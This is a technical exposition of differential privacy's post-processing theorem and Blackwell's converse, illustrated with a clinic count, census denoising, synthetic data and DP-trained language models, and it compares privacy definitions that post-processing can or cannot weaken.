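T(P, Q) = T(Inv(Proc(P)), Inv(Proc(Q))) ≥ T(Proc(P), Proc(Q)) ≥ T(P, Q),

and all of these curves must be equal. Changing units, adding a known constant and encoding a file in another format all leave the curve where it was.

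A map can discard information without weakening the attacker's test, provided that the likelihood ratio can still be computed from the output. The Neyman–Pearson rule uses only that ratio. Suppose the clinic released 100 independent noisy counts and somebody kept only their average, a. Nobody could recover the 100 counts from a, but the likelihood ratio of the whole list is exp(100(a − 100.5)), which depends on the counts only through a. The average is therefore as useful to an attacker as the list. Either one gives the curve G₁₀, which leaves Alice practically no privacy.

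With Laplace noise and ε = 1, every figure of 101 or more is exactly e times as likely with Alice as without her, and every figure of 100 or less is e times as likely without her. The clinic could publish 101 in place of anything higher and 100 in place of anything lower, and Alice's trade-off curve would not change. With Gaussian noise, the same trimming cuts detection at a 0.1% false alarm rate from 1.8% to 0.3%. Before trimming, a figure of 101 is 1.6 times as likely with Alice as without her and a figure of 105 is 90 times as likely, and an attacker who wants few false alarms needs to tell those two figures apart. Whenever a map merges outputs with different likelihood ratios, the attacker detects less at the false alarm rates whose threshold lies between those ratios.

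### Cleaning up published statistics

Rounding satisfies the assumptions because the rule is the same for every dataset. Setting a negative noisy count to zero does too, because it is public knowledge that counts can't be negative.

The US Census Bureau uses post-processing on a huge scale. It adds noise to more than 10 billion statistics and releases the results as a public file. The noisy figures are inconsistent with one another, so the counts for a county's blocks, for example, don't sum to the count for the county. A program called TopDown therefore searches for whole, non-negative numbers that are consistent and stay close to the noisy ones. In *Denoising the US Census*, Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a replacement called BlueDown, which combines the measurements from all six geographic levels by least squares before it enforces the remaining constraints. Its errors on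 county and tract data are 8–50% smaller than TopDown's.

BlueDown has the same privacy guarantee as TopDown because it reads the same noisy file, and any sharper analysis of that noise would apply to both. Google researchers could therefore improve a 2020 release years later without any additional privacy loss. They couldn't check the errors directly against the true counts, which are confidential.

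However, both programs also take a second input. The Bureau publishes each state's total population and the number of housing units in each block exactly, and the programs force their results to match these figures. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes the figures as excluded from the privacy accounting as a matter of policy. If two datasets agree on all of them, the map is the same and the theorem applies. If the datasets differ because Alice is in only one of them, the state totals differ by one, and the theorem does not guarantee her privacy.

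### Synthetic data

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published a synthetic table of 165,915 births from 2014, with one row per birth. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, describe how they helped make it. They trained a statistical model on the registry with differential privacy (ε = 9.98, δ = 0) and drew records from the model. Here Proc is the sampling program, which takes only the model as input, not the registry, so the theorem's assumptions hold however many records it draws.

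Officials then asked that no row in the table be unique, even though no row described a real birth. Another program altered the synthetic table to meet this requirement without reading the registry, so it did not weaken the privacy guarantee. The team also wanted to compare candidate tables with the true data and keep a good one, which does require reading the registry. Hod and Canetti used a differentially private selection algorithm for this step and counted it within the privacy budget. If they had picked the best-looking table by eye, the sampling step would still have been post-processing, but the release as a whole would not have been.

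The theorem applies to weak guarantees as well as strong ones. With an ε of 9.98, an output can be up to about 21,600 times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbour, and no amount of sampling strengthens that guarantee. Hod and Canetti call this ε high in theory but in the middle of the range for past releases.

*Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs* (2025) likewise relies on the theorem to conclude that a generated text dataset has the same (ε, δ) guarantee as the language model that produced it.

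### Further training on public data

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, from scratch with DP-SGD and released it for anyone to download. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training the downloaded model further on public text applies a map to its weights. The training code and the new text are constants in that map, and the random order of the examples is independent of the original data, so the resulting model keeps the guarantee.

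The condition fails if somebody picks the new text by comparing it with the private training data. If Alice's letter is also in the public text, the theorem still holds for the private copy, but the model may memorise the letter from the public one.

Post-processing also preserves the guarantee only as the developers stated it. VaultGemma's unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and each repeat counts as a separate unit, so the whole document has less protection than the headline figures suggest. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, came from earlier models and was not built with differential privacy. If any of the private text shaped its vocabulary, the guarantee does not cover that leak.

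Most developers train in the opposite order, on public data first and then on sensitive data with DP-SGD. That order doesn't use the theorem, because the public weights are a fixed starting point and the guarantee covers only the sensitive data. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that the more the public data resembles the sensitive data, the better the model performs and the harder it is to believe that the public data was harmless. VaultGemma's developers object that the large public dataset gets no protection.

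A developer who trains a model with DP-SGD and publishes only the final version is post-processing the full record of training. Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024) prove in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* that withholding the intermediate models strictly improves the trade-off curve for some kinds of training.

### Answers from a private model

When a model trained with DP-SGD answers a question, Proc takes the weights and the question and returns text. The privacy guarantee holds for any number of questions because every answer comes from the same weights. Similarly, if the clinic told every caller the same 100.7, a thousand callers together would learn no more than one.

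The alternative is private prediction, in which the operator keeps an ordinary model or the raw data behind an interface and adds noise to each answer. Each answer then draws on the private data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) draws this contrast, and *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the accumulating loss as a limitation of its own method, which uses up some of the privacy budget with every token it generates. Private prediction may be worthwhile if the model will answer few questions, because it spares the operator the burden of private training.

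Private training protects the training data but not what users type. *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a user's long document before it leaves the user's machine. A remote language model reads the noisy document in chunks, updates a short written memory after each one, and answers the question from the last chunk and the memory. These steps are all post-processing of the noisy document, so the privacy guarantee limits what the company running the model can learn about the original, however capable the model is. The proof treats the question as fixed, so it does not cover private details in the question itself.

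Noise often garbles the names and numbers in the answer, so a program on the user's machine replaces the garbled words with the originals from the clean document. The theorem doesn't cover this step because it reads the private text again. Liu and colleagues claim protection only for what the remote company sees, so their guarantee still holds, but it wouldn't protect a user who posted the corrected answer online.

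## Blackwell's converse theorem

Post-processing can only raise a trade-off curve. Around 1950 the statistician David Blackwell proved the converse: if one curve lies on or above another, some post-processing leads from the lower curve to the higher one. Dong and colleagues state the theorem as follows. Let P and Q be distributions on one output space, and let P′ and Q′ be distributions on another. Then

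T(P, Q) ≤ T(P′, Q′) at every false alarm rate

if and only if a randomised algorithm Proc exists with Proc(P) = P′ and Proc(Q) = Q′.

The same algorithm, Proc, must convert P into P′ and Q into Q′, and it receives only a sample, not the name of the distribution the sample came from. (If it received the name, it could ignore the sample and draw a fresh value from P′ or Q′.) The "if" half is the post-processing theorem. The "only if" half is more surprising, because a trade-off curve describes only how well yes-or-no tests perform, whereas Proc has to reproduce two whole distributions.

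### Making a noisier count from an accurate one

The standard pair for μ = 2 is N(0,1) and N(2,1). Their curve G₂ lies below G₁, so there must be an algorithm that turns them into N(0,1) and N(1,1). One such algorithm halves the output and adds independent noise from N(0, 0.75). Halving changes the means from 0 and 2 to 0 and 1 and reduces both variances from 1 to 0.25. The noise brings both variances back to 1 without changing the means.

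Multiplying by ν/μ and adding N(0, 1 − ν²/μ²) noise converts any μ to a smaller ν. This fails when ν is larger than μ because the added variance would be negative. No other algorithm works either, because G_ν then lies below G_μ and post-processing cannot lower a trade-off function.

A clinic could use this to release a count to two audiences. Suppose it gives health officials the count with noise N(0, 0.25), for which μ = 2, and wants to publish the count with its usual noise, N(0, 1). If it makes the public figure by adding N(0, 0.75) noise to the officials' figure, somebody who obtains both learns no more about Alice than the officials do. If it instead adds fresh N(0, 1) noise to the true count, the two releases together have μ = √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, by the composition rule that Dong and colleagues prove for Gaussian noise.

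### Why a higher curve is enough

Kairouz and colleagues represent a release by the set of all pairs of error rates that attackers, including those who make random choices, can achieve from it. The trade-off curve is the lower edge of this region. Reversing all of an attacker's answers turns error rates (α, β) into (1 − α, 1 − β), so the lower edge also determines the upper one. Therefore, if one release's curve lies on or below another's, its region contains the other's.

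When the second release has only two possible outputs, the algorithm follows directly from this containment. Suppose the clinic wants to replace its noisy count with a yes-or-no answer about Alice that is wrong 40% of the time, whether or not she is a patient. The point (0.4, 0.4) lies in the region of the noisy count, so some test on the count has those error rates, and the algorithm publishes that test's result. One such test answers "yes" when the count exceeds 100.5 and "no" otherwise, which is wrong 30.9% of the time, and then flips the answer with probability 0.239, which raises the error rate to 40%.

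With more outputs, each threshold on the second release still corresponds to a test on the first, but it isn't obvious that these tests combine into one algorithm. A proof for finitely many outputs uses games in which the attacker sees an output, chooses an action, and receives a payoff that depends on the action and on whether Alice is present.

Suppose no algorithm turns (P, Q) into (P′, Q′). The pairs that algorithms can produce from (P, Q) form a convex set, because an algorithm can choose at random between two others, and (P′, Q′) lies outside this set. A plane then separates (P′, Q′) from the set, and its coefficients are the payoffs of a game in which the attacker earns strictly more with the second release than with the first. So to prove that an algorithm exists, it is enough to show that the attacker can do at least as well in every game with the first release, which has the lower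 curve.

Suppose the attacker starts at even odds, and let x be the probability that Alice is present after the attacker sees the output. The expected payoff of each action is a straight line in x. The attacker picks the highest line, so the best payoff is a convex function of x made of straight pieces. Any such function is one straight line plus a sum of ramps, each of which is zero up to a kink and rises steadily after it. The line's average is the same for every release, because x always averages 50%. Each ramp is, up to scale, the best payoff from a simple bet in which the attacker can stay out, or say "present" and win 1 if right and lose h if wrong. The best average from that bet is half the maximum of (1 − β) − hα over the release's curve, and a lower curve can only increase it. The attacker therefore does at least as well with the lower-curve release on every ramp, and so in every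 game.

*Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi, 2025) proves that these "hockey-stick" bets are enough to decide the question for two datasets. The proof connects f-DP to quantitative information flow, the study of how much programs leak about secret inputs.

### Simulating any private mechanism

Randomised response can publish a single yes-or-no answer to whether Alice is in the data, which is true with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 73% at ε = 1. That one answer is enough to simulate any ε-differentially private mechanism on the same pair of datasets. Let p′(z) and q′(z) be the probabilities that the mechanism outputs z without Alice and with her. The simulator draws z with probability

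(e^ε · q′(z) − p′(z)) / (e^ε − 1) after a "yes",

(e^ε · p′(z) − q′(z)) / (e^ε − 1) after a "no".

Each expression sums to 1 over all z, and neither is negative because ε-differential privacy keeps p′ and q′ within a factor e^ε of each other. If Alice is present, weighting the first by e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the second by 1/(1 + e^ε) gives q′(z). If she is absent, the weights swap and the result is p′(z). For the clinic's count with Laplace noise at ε = 1, a simulator that receives a "yes" never publishes a figure below 100, and publishes 101 or more 68% of the time. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (Dong, Durfee and Rogers, 2020) credits Murtagh and Vadhan with an explicit construction for this case.

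To allow a δ, Kairouz and colleagues add two outputs that reveal the truth outright. At the clinic's ε = 1 and δ = 0.127, the probabilities are:

| Output | Alice absent | Alice present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "certainly absent" | 0.127 | 0 |
| "probably absent" | 0.638 | 0.235 |
| "probably present" | 0.235 | 0.638 |
| "certainly present" | 0 | 0.127 |

The first and last rows have probability δ, and the middle rows split the remaining 1 − δ as in ordinary randomised response. The trade-off curve is f_{ε,δ}. Every (ε, δ)-private mechanism has a trade-off curve on or above f_{ε,δ}, so by Blackwell's theorem some algorithm turns these four outputs into the mechanism's output on the chosen pair.

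For the clinic's Gaussian count, when the simulator receives "certainly present", it draws a figure above 101.5 with probability proportional to the amount by which the density with Alice exceeds e times the density without her. When it receives "certainly absent", it draws a figure below 99.5 in the same way, with the two densities swapped. The densities that remain after removing these two excesses are within a factor e of each other, so the formulas for "yes" and "no" apply to them.

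The four-output mechanism is therefore the worst that an (ε, δ) guarantee permits. Kairouz and colleagues used it to find the exact privacy loss over k releases by replacing k arbitrary mechanisms with k runs of this one and counting outcomes.

Fernandes and colleagues give a recipe for the worst mechanism of any curve made of straight segments. The mechanism has one output per segment, whose probability is the segment's width when Alice is absent and the segment's drop when she is present. (A vertical drop from 1 to f(0) counts as a segment.) Applying the recipe to f_{ε,δ} gives the table above. For a symmetric curve, the worst mechanism amounts to drawing an ε from a public lottery and then running randomised response at that ε. In the table, the lottery picks an infinite ε, which means a truthful answer, with probability 0.127.

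Dong, Durfee and Rogers apply the same idea to exponential mechanisms, which choose an option from a list, such as the most common diagnosis, with a probability that grows exponentially with the option's score. The logarithm of such a mechanism's likelihood ratio always stays within a window of width ε, while ε-differential privacy alone allows a window of width 2ε. A randomised response whose two outputs have log-likelihood ratios at the ends of the window can simulate the mechanism. For the same privacy loss, an analyst who fixes all the queries in advance can run about four times as many as the bound for arbitrary mechanisms allows. An analyst who chooses each query after seeing earlier answers can cause slightly more loss, because the position of the window can vary with those answers.

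### The Blackwell order

If some algorithm turns (P, Q) into (P′, Q′), then P and Q are at least as easy to tell apart as P′ and Q′, and (P, Q) comes first in what statisticians call the Blackwell order. Some pairs cannot be ranked this way. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the clinic's attacker can achieve slightly lower equal error rates than with N(0,1) noise, but much less detection at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The trade-off curves cross, so no algorithm turns either noisy count into the other.

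Pandey and colleagues describe the same order in terms of an attacker's chance of being wrong. Let λ be the attacker's initial probability that Alice is present, and let b(λ) be the smallest possible probability of a wrong verdict. One pair is at least as hard to tell apart as another exactly when its b(λ) is at least as high for every λ. For the clinic's Gaussian count, b(0.5) is 0.309. At λ = 0.1, an attacker who always says "absent" is wrong 10% of the time, and the best use of the count lowers this only to 9.9%.

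Let D be any privacy measure that assigns a number to a pair of distributions and never rises under post-processing. If T(P, Q) ≤ T(P′, Q′), Blackwell's theorem supplies an algorithm that turns the first pair into the second, so D(P′, Q′) ≤ D(P, Q). If the two curves are equal, the reverse inequality also holds, so D(P, Q) = D(P′, Q′). Every such measure is therefore a function of the trade-off curve, a result that Su calls a representation theorem. For instance, the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, is the maximum of 1 − α − f(α) over α.

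A function of the trade-off curve can satisfy post-processing and still be a poor measure of privacy. For example, a measure that is always zero ranks all mechanisms as equally private. A useful measure should rank one pair of distributions as easier to distinguish than another only when an algorithm can convert the first pair into the second. The ordering by trade-off curves has this property, which is the sense in which Dong and colleagues call f-DP the most informative definition.

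A single (ε, δ) pair has no such converse. The clinic's Gaussian count and the release from the clinic that sometimes publishes Alice's record outright share the pair (1, 0.127), but no post-processing turns either release into the other.

### Rényi divergences rank some pairs wrongly

The obvious repair is to use many numbers instead of one. The δ for every ε does recover a symmetric curve, as the duality between curves and pairs shows. Rényi differential privacy, which many researchers use because its losses are easy to add up over repeated releases, also has a whole family of numbers. The Rényi divergence of order γ > 1 is

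D_γ(P, Q) = (1/(γ − 1)) · ln E_Q[(p/q)^γ],

and the definition requires it to stay below a limit for every pair of neighbours. High orders give more weight to outputs with extreme likelihood ratios. It would be reasonable to expect that the divergences of all orders together determine the ranking.

In their appendix, Dong and colleagues show that they don't, by comparing randomised response at ε with Gaussian noise at μ = ε. The Gaussian pair has D_γ = γε²/2. For randomised response,

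D_γ = (1/(γ − 1)) · ln[cosh(ε(γ − ½)) / cosh(ε/2)],

where cosh x is the average of e^x and e^−x. The function cosh x · exp(−x²/2) falls as x grows from zero, and comparing its values at ε/2 and ε(γ − ½) shows that randomised response never has the larger divergence. At ε = 1 and order 2, the figures are 0.74 for randomised response and 1 for the Gaussian pair. At order 10 they are 0.97 and 5. By every Rényi divergence, then, the Gaussian release leaks more.

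Yet an attacker can get both error rates down to 0.269 against randomised response at ε = 1, but only to 0.309 against the Gaussian count, so no algorithm can turn the count into the randomised response. Dong and colleagues prove that this gap exists for small ε, where the total variation distance is about 0.5ε for randomised response and 0.4ε for Gaussian noise.

This matters to anyone who converts a Rényi guarantee into a limit on attacks. Randomised response at ε = 1 meets every Rényi bound that 1-GDP implies, but the best GDP guarantee it satisfies is 1.23-GDP. A trade-off curve determines the Rényi divergences exactly, but converting those divergences back into a curve has to allow for the worst mechanism consistent with them.

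A designer who keeps the whole curve still has to choose which curve to promise. Dong and colleagues favour G_μ because the combined curve of many small releases often approaches it. Pandey and colleagues study which limits are possible in general. They show that, when Alice is absent, the logarithm of the limiting likelihood ratio q/p must have an infinitely divisible distribution. This means that for every n, it is distributed as the sum of n independent, identically distributed parts.

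The normal distribution qualifies, and so does the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. Suppose that each of n releases shows a particular output with probability 1/n if Alice is absent and 2/n if she is present. When n is large, the number of times the attacker sees that output is approximately Poisson, with mean 1 if Alice is absent and 2 if she is present. The resulting curve is not G_μ for any μ.

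Pandey and colleagues also settle a conjecture that Dong and colleagues left open, by showing that s² always equals 2k when the limiting log-ratio is normal with mean −k and variance s². The relation reflects that q/p averages 1 over P, which forces exp(−k + s²/2) = 1. In the clinic example, the log-ratio is the published figure minus 100.5, and it has mean −0.5 and variance 1.

### More than two datasets

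The simulator's formulas contain p′ and q′, the mechanism's output distributions on one particular pair of datasets, so a different pair needs a different simulator. Dong, Durfee and Rogers state this dependence for their construction. It does not affect a privacy proof, because the pair is fixed at the start. But it means that two mechanisms can have the same curve on every pair without being interchangeable.

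For example, suppose the receptionist knows that the clinic's 101st patient is Alice, Bob or Carol. Release A names, at random, one of the two who are not the patient. Release B names the patient with probability ½ and otherwise publishes nothing. An attacker trying to tell Alice from Bob gets no help from A's output "not Carol", which has probability ½ in either case, but can identify the patient from either of A's other outputs. Under B, the attacker also identifies the patient with probability ½ and otherwise learns nothing. Both releases therefore have the curve max(0, ½ − α), and the same holds for the other two pairs of candidates.

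Even so, no algorithm turns A into B, because B sometimes identifies the patient with certainty and every output of A fits two people. No algorithm turns B into A either, because when B publishes nothing, the patient could be any of the three, and the algorithm would still have to name somebody who is certainly not the patient. An attacker who initially considers all three people equally likely and has to name the patient succeeds with probability 2/3 under B and 1/2 under A. If the attacker has to name somebody who is *not* the patient, the probability of success is 1 under A and 5/6 under B.

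The proof by games does not extend to three candidate datasets, because beliefs about three candidates take two numbers to describe, and a convex function of two variables is not generally a sum of ramps. Fernandes and colleagues recall a known result that holds for any number of datasets: one release can be converted into another exactly when the first does at least as well as the second in every game. Trade-off curves cover only the games with two candidates. So f-DP is the most informative definition among those that compare output distributions two at a time, and Su's representation theorem takes that restriction as an axiom.

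Kairouz and colleagues consider several parties who each hold one private bit and want to compute functions of everybody's bits, communicating for as many rounds as they like. Each party's dataset is a single bit with only two possible values, so one simulator works for both. Therefore, no (ε, δ)-private protocol, however interactive, gives more accurate results than a single round in which every party publishes its bit through the four-output randomised response.

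Even for a single pair, a curve does not record *which* outputs suggest that Alice is present. Fernandes and colleagues note that this matters when a mechanism secretly chooses between two others. For example, randomised response has the same curve as a version that always gives the opposite answer, since an attacker who knows which one is running can undo the reversal. A mechanism that secretly flips a fair coin to choose between two copies of randomised response is still randomised response, but one that chooses this way between randomised response and its opposite says "yes" half of the time whether or not Alice is present. To find the curve of such a mixture, the designer needs the output distributions themselves.

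## Privacy definitions that post-processing can weaken

Post-processing cannot weaken f-differential privacy, but some other privacy definitions limit a quantity that can increase when someone rounds, merges or relabels a published result. A mechanism can satisfy such a definition before the processing and violate it afterwards, even though the processing never uses the private data.

### Limiting the chance of a large loss

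The privacy loss of an output is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability on the real dataset to its probability on a neighbouring one. Under ε-differential privacy, this loss never exceeds ε. With Gaussian noise, the loss exceeds ε on rare outputs, so in 2008 Machanavajjhala and other researchers proposed probabilistic differential privacy. It allows the loss to exceed ε with probability at most δ, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, whichever of the two is the real one.

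Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, and a mechanism's output distribution is P on one dataset and Q on its neighbour. P gives a with probability 0.01 and b otherwise, while Q always gives b. The privacy loss is infinite for a and about zero for b, so under P it exceeds ε with probability 0.01, which is within δ. Now suppose a program relabels b as a with probability 0.005. The probability of a becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.01495 under P and 0.005 under Q. The ratio is 2.99, so the loss for a is ln 2.99 ≈ 1.1. The loss now exceeds ε with probability about 0.015, which is more than δ, so the guarantee fails.

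The relabelling does not help an attacker. An output of a proved which dataset was the real one before the relabelling, but is only weak evidence afterwards. Ordinary (1, 0.01)-differential privacy still holds, and the δ needed at ε = 1 falls from 0.01 to 0.01495 − e × 0.005 ≈ 0.0014.

The same thing happens with the clinic's count. If Alice is a patient, the loss exceeds 1 when the published figure is above 101.5, which has probability 0.31. If the clinic instead publishes only whether that figure exceeds 100.8, a "yes" has probability 0.579 with Alice and 0.212 without her. The ratio is 2.73, so the loss is just above 1. The chance of a loss above 1 has risen from 0.31 to 0.58, although the answer is never more useful to an attacker than the count.

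The slope of the trade-off curve explains this. Where the slope is −e^ε, the attacker's threshold is a loss of ε, so the failure probability is the detection rate at which the curve stops being steeper than −e^ε. For the noisy count and ε = 1, this happens at a detection rate of 31%. The curve for the yes-or-no answer is higher, but its first segment is straight and slightly steeper than −e up to a detection rate of 58%.

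Merging a rare output that violates the privacy limit with a more common one that satisfies it can produce an output that violates the limit. Kifer and Lin (2012), in *An Axiomatic View of Statistical Privacy and Utility*, give an example that they credit to Ilya Mironov, with ε = ln 2. One output has probability 0.1 on the first dataset and 0.2 on the second, exactly the ratio allowed. Another has probability 0 on the first and 0.01 on the second. Merging them gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.21, just over the limit, and the probability that the guarantee holds drops from 0.99 to 0.79.

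People often explain the δ of (ε, δ)-differential privacy as the probability that the loss exceeds ε, but the thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* points out that this describes the probabilistic definition. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, explain δ in this way too. In fact δ is only a lower bound on that probability, as Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026) show in *Information Leakage Envelopes*. Writing L for the loss,

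δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L))].

An output whose loss is barely above ε adds almost nothing to δ, while one with infinite loss adds its full probability. For the clinic at ε = 1, δ is 0.127 and the failure probability is 0.31. However, δ does limit the chance of a larger loss. The probability that L exceeds 2ε is at most δ/(1 − e^−ε), which is 0.20 for the clinic, and the actual probability is 0.067.

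The weighting is also why δ survives post-processing. An output with probabilities p and q contributes max(0, p − e^ε·q), and merging outputs can never increase their total contribution. The probabilistic definition instead counts all of p whenever p exceeds e^ε·q.

### Concentrated differential privacy

Dwork and Rothblum's concentrated differential privacy (2016) limits the mean of the privacy loss L and its spread around that mean. Deviations from the mean must be no more extreme than those of a normal variable with some standard deviation τ, which means E[exp(λ(L − E[L]))] ≤ exp(λ²τ²/2) for every λ. Bun and Steinke (2016) showed that post-processing can break this condition.

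One mechanism adds N(0,1) noise to a secret that is either −1 or 1. Its privacy loss is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so τ = 2. A program then reports only whether the output is above 3, below −3 or in between. Most outputs land in the middle, where the loss is zero, so the mean loss falls from 2 to 0.15. An output above 3 is still about 720 times as likely when the secret is 1 as when it is −1. That is a loss of 6.6, which is now much further from the mean. At λ = 2, the definition requires the average of e^(λ(loss − mean loss)) to be at most e⁸, or about 2,980. The original mechanism meets this limit exactly, but the processed one exceeds it, with an average of about 8,700.

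If the mean is not subtracted, the same average falls from about 163,000 to 11,700. Bun and Steinke therefore removed the subtraction from the definition. The result, zero-concentrated differential privacy, requires the Rényi divergence of order γ to be at most ργ for every γ > 1. Processing cannot increase a Rényi divergence, so the new definition is closed under post-processing. The clinic's count satisfies it with ρ = ½. Bun and Steinke also showed that processing can worsen the parameters of the older definition by at most constant factors.

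### When ε depends on the output

A clinic may not know in advance how much noise it can tolerate. It could compute a very noisy figure, then reduce the noise step by step until the figure is accurate enough. The final ε then depends on the results. Ligett and other researchers introduced "ex-post" privacy for such cases in 2017. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (Räisä, Koskela and Honkela, 2026) contains the first proof that a version of it survives post-processing.

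The post-processing property was hard to state in the original notation, because ε is a function of the mechanism's output and may not be defined for a processed output. One could assign each processed output the largest ε of any original output that might have produced it, but if ε ranges from 0.1 to 10 and the processing discards the noise level, every processed output gets an ε of 10. Räisä and colleagues instead make ε part of the output. Later programs may read both the result and its ε, but the mechanism's original ε stays attached to whatever they produce.

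The table gives their findings. The last column concerns the Brownian mechanism, the Gaussian method for reducing noise step by step. It correlates the noise so that the latest figure contains everything the earlier ones revealed, and the privacy losses from the steps don't accumulate.

| Ex-post definition | Closed under post-processing? | Covers the Brownian mechanism? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure: the loss never exceeds the announced ε | Yes | No |
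| Probabilistic: it does so with probability at most δ | No | Yes |
| Approximate: modelled on (ε, δ)-differential privacy | Undecided | Yes |
| Rényi | Yes | Yes |

Post-processing can weaken the probabilistic version because, when the announced ε is always the same, that version is equivalent to probabilistic differential privacy. Räisä and colleagues leave the approximate version for later work, but in their notation the usual proof for (ε, δ) appears to show that post-processing preserves it. For any fixed random draws used in post-processing, every event about the processed result and its ε corresponds to an event about the original result and the same ε.

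Their own definition starts from the ordinary Rényi condition and moves ε inside the average:

E[e^((1 − γ)ε) · (p/q)^γ] ≤ 1,

where the average is over results and announced values of ε on the neighbouring dataset. Processing leaves each announced ε alone, so the usual inequality for Rényi divergences applies separately to the outputs that share a value of ε. For the Brownian mechanism, the resulting bounds are almost the same as the earlier probabilistic ones, provided that a conversion they conjecture is valid. They tested the method by generating synthetic census records, raising ε through seven values from 0.01 to 1 until a classifier trained on the records was accurate enough on private validation data. They expect some loss in converting their guarantee into limits on attacks, and suggest an ex-post form of f-DP as a next step.

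### The case for an axiom

Kifer and Lin treat a privacy definition as a set of algorithms that a data holder trusts. Under their axiom of transformation invariance, if a mechanism is in the set, so is the same mechanism followed by any program whose randomness is independent of the data and of the mechanism. They argue from consistency that a definition would be hard to defend if it let an agency publish the number of people in New York and the number in New Jersey but not the sum. The axiom also rules out relying on encryption. Decryption is a program, so a definition that counts an encrypted database as private must also count the raw database as private.

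Meiser (2018) argues, and Räisä and colleagues agree, that a guarantee was never real if an adversary can weaken it just by processing the output.

Kifer and Lin add a second axiom, that choosing at random between two acceptable mechanisms is also acceptable. They then consider all definitions that limit an event's probability on one dataset based on its probability on the neighbouring dataset. Under the two axioms, the upper limit must be a concave curve. If the event is "the attacker says 'present'", that curve gives the highest detection rate at each false alarm rate, so it is 1 − f in the notation of Dong and colleagues. Kifer and Lin plot one such curve by shifting a normal distribution by one standard deviation. This is 1 − G₁, the clinic's curve, and they plotted it seven years before Dong and colleagues proposed Gaussian differential privacy.

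The axioms can't define privacy on their own, since a definition that accepts every algorithm satisfies both. *Differential Privacy from Axioms*, by Blanc, Pires and Pitassi, uses four other requirements and doesn't assume closure under post-processing. A privacy measure must not worsen when the input records are reordered or remapped, must reject algorithms that reveal nearly the whole dataset, must grow slowly under composition, and must be able to improve in proportion to the amount of data. For statistical tasks, any algorithm that is private by such a measure has a differentially private equivalent that needs only polynomially more data.

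The argument uses post-processing only in the second requirement, where an adversary may run any program on the output to reconstruct the records. The measure itself need not be closed under post-processing. For example, if the score of every mechanism that publishes a single bit were doubled, the measure would still satisfy all four requirements up to constant factors, but cutting a longer output down to one bit could raise the score.

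### k-anonymity

A table is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying attributes that an intruder might know, such as birth year, sex and postcode, appears in at least k rows. Kifer and Lin observe that this rule is easy to break without the original data. Replacing the identifying attributes in each row with a random number makes every row unique. They accept that this adds no risk, and may even reduce it, but the table is no longer k-anonymous.

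Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, who defend k-anonymity, agree that post-processing can break its rule, but they blame the rule's wording. They argue that processing cannot raise the probability of re-identification because it has no access to the original data. They prefer probabilistic k-anonymity, which is closed under post-processing. It requires that an intruder who knows the method and has any outside dataset can link a record to the right person with probability at most 1/k.

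Their reply is correct about the best possible intruder, who could do the processing themselves. But the same argument holds for a clinic that publishes its raw files, so it doesn't show that the risk was low in the first place. Nor does a table with k matching rows guarantee a risk of 1/k. In 2022 Cohen showed that if a method generalises each record no more than necessary, an intruder who knows the method can sometimes undo part of the generalisation. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez answer that such minimal methods are rare in practice, and that the probabilistic version excludes them anyway. In effect, their defence replaces the rule about matching rows with a limit on what an attacker can do. That limit covers only re-identification. If all k people who match Alice have the same diagnosis, the intruder still learns hers.

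### Who does the processing

*Persuasive Privacy* (Bon, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) splits closure under post-processing into two properties. It models a release as a game between a sender, who holds the data, and a receiver, who acts on the output. In receiver post-processing, the receiver has the original output and computes something from it. In sender post-processing, the sender computes something from the original output and releases only the result. Closure under sender post-processing is the stronger property, and it is what most papers mean by closure under post-processing.

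Probabilistic differential privacy still holds when the original output is released with the processed one. Given the original output, the processed one has the same distribution on both datasets, so it cancels from the likelihood ratio and the loss of the two together equals the loss of the original. The guarantee can weaken when the processed output is released alone, as the relabelling example shows. Bon and colleagues say that this is no drawback for privacy and only restricts how people can prove guarantees. They suggest releasing the original output as well. If the clinic published its noisy count next to the answer to "above 100.8?", the chance of a loss above 1 would go back to 0.31.

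Whether that is reassuring depends on how receivers behave. Suppose an insurer refuses cover to anyone whose odds of being a patient have risen by a factor of e or more. If it sees the count and uses all of it, it refuses Alice 31% of the time. If it sees only the yes or no, it refuses her 58% of the time, and it also refuses her more often when she is not a patient. Bon and colleagues assume a receiver who makes the best use of everything released and so has no reason to ignore the count. Meiser's objection applies to any receiver, including one who ignores it.

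The remedy also restricts what developers can release. A developer who proved the probabilistic guarantee for all the noisy gradients of a DP-SGD run could not release only the final model under that guarantee. They would have to publish the gradients too or find another proof.

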